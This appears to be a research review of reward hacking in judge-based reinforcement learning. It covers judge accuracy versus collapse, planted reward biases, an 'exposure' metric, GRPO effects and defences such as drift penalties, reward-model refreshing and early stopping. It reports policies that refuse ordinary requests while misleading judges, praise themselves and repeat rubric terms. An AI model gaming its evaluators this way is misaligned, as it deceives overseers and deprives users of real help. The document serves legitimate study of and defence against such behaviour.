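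The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers didn't predict whether policies trained against them would collapse. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but didn't reason scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 89.3. Policies trained against the first collapsed as usual, but those trained against the second kept improving according to the gold judge.

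When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a 350-word essay, and to surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch them. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test on which GPT-4.1 was the judge. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 were both misled, although neither had been used to train the policy.

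An answer key makes the damage easier to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems with a judge that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for four of the pairings on problems held back from training.

| Judge and policy (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Correct solutions, before and after |
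|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, policy 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, policy 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, policy 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, policy 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The better a judge was at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training, the less the policy tended to exploit its errors. But even the best judge came to accept more solutions while the policy solved no more problems. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so it could have learned more from a better signal. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve with the answer key either, so the judge may not be the reason it made no progress.

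In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a flaw into the reward by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Hahm and colleagues created the same kind of link between quality and the word "AI".

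One of the self-praising policies scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard has some of the same preferences as the biased judge.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one it will exploit first with a quantity they call exposure:

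exposure = rate at which the policy produces a faulty pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of faulty answers that earn a reward. The table shows two experiments with the same judge and 256 answers per step. In each, the researchers taught the policy two faulty patterns before training began.

| Experiment | Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded answers per step |
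|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

The policy exploited A first in experiment 1 and B first in experiment 2. The judge's bias toward B was the same in both experiments, so someone who tested only the judge would have predicted B both times. Someone who looked only at the policy's tendencies would have predicted C in experiment 2.

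The main study had 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge's errors in 12 of them, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's production rate alone predicted it in 2. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before 10 further runs, and those based on exposure were correct in 9.

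A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers again poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of a balanced set of the policy's answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was right on only 93.3% but had fewer of the relevant weaknesses, and a policy exploited it in one run out of three. Fixing a single flaw also helped little. In two runs, the researchers blocked the first pattern the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

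All the exploitation in the main study occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy rarely solved. This happened because the researchers trained with GRPO, which divides the difference between an answer's score and its group's average by the spread of the group's scores. A reward therefore has more effect when few answers in the group receive one.

If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, the advantage of each accepted answer is

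√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.8. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. A faulty answer that the judge accepted therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one, because fewer correct answers competed with it. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

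The conditions in these experiments made prediction easier. The researchers used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number answers that they could check against a hidden key. They also had to plant the faulty patterns during fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained any of them. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, but only 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two patterns each. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in all six.

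### When there is no answer key

Exposure is much harder to calculate for helpfulness, because someone has to decide which of the accepted answers are bad. The faults may also be more common from the start. A policy rarely answers a maths problem with a lone bracket, but it may sound overconfident in a large share of its answers. If the judge even slightly prefers confident answers, the policy could then gain a lot of reward by sounding confident, and on any single answer the judge's preference would be hard to distinguish from a preference for quality. Anthropic's researchers noticed the stock comforting phrases of their overtrained models by reading the answers.

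In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict what a computer system will show after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factuality and realism. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

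The team made three changes:

- They mixed the judge's scores with verdicts from code, in a ratio of nine to one. The code checks whether a prediction is correct, and praise has no effect on it.
- They told the judge which parts of a prediction have only one right value and must match it exactly.
- They passed only the prediction itself to the judge, so that it never saw the policy's reasoning, where the policy could also praise itself.

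A team training a chat model can easily copy the third change. The first two require a correct output for code to check against, and a request for advice on a difficult conversation with a sister doesn't have one.

### Fixed pairs, new rounds and continuous scoring

How far a policy can exploit a judge depends partly on how often the judge labels the policy's new answers during training. With a fixed set of preference pairs, as in UltraFeedback, the judge labels everything before training starts, so the policy can't try something new and be rewarded for it. But it can still exaggerate any difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, and the model wrote 81.

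Training on fixed pairs can also lead to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Adding a correction for answer length to the training objective didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

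Repeated rounds of training give the policy more chances to find the judge's errors. If the judge happens to favor a quirk in one round, the updated policy produces it more often, so it appears in more of the next round's pairs. Something like this may explain why answers more than doubled in length in the original self-rewarding experiment. However, that policy was trained on new verdicts only twice, and the researchers could read its answers between rounds.

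With continuous scoring, the policy changes in response to the judge's scores at every step. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs had 300 of these updates and generated 76,800 answers. These repeated updates make continuous scoring the riskiest of the three methods for a given judge, although a long run on fixed pairs can still drift further than a short continuous one. The extra search also has benefits. When Google had a judge score answers directly during training, evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained through a fixed reward model.

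Some leading developers now accept this trade-off. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers against rubrics during training, Kimi K2 compares its answers in pairs, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. The developers don't report whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

### Limiting drift and refreshing the judge

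The oldest defence is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold judge's scores collapsed in a similar way with all four. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty, so their runs don't show whether one would have prevented the exploitation.

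A second defence is to keep the reward model up to date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes overoptimization to the staleness that Lee and colleagues described. Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers reduces it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

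βd log k

to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. This is an extrapolation from their formula, and it assumes that the new labels are as good as the gold model's. If a judge that favours long answers labels each new round, the updated reward model will still favour them.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes using the policy's internal activations to adapt the reward model throughout training. As an example of an error the policy can exploit, it describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead varies the grading criteria during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy is learning to score well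 with the training judge specifically.

### Better judges, other judges and early stopping

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how much a better judge can help. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models periodically checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

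The policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, also did worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

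A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without rubrics. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content.

Since HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, stopping there would have produced a better policy. The training judge's reward gave no reason to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. The researchers therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured

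gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the three-model panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. A team could use the gap to decide when to stop training without running a panel. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it's unlikely to reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

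Other language models can catch flaws specific to the training judge, but two of them misjudged Liu and colleagues' refusing policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system against human judgments that weren't used in training. The result still depends on what people are asked. In Li and colleagues' study at Tencent, evaluators preferred the partly trained model's answers but marked fewer of them as satisfactory.
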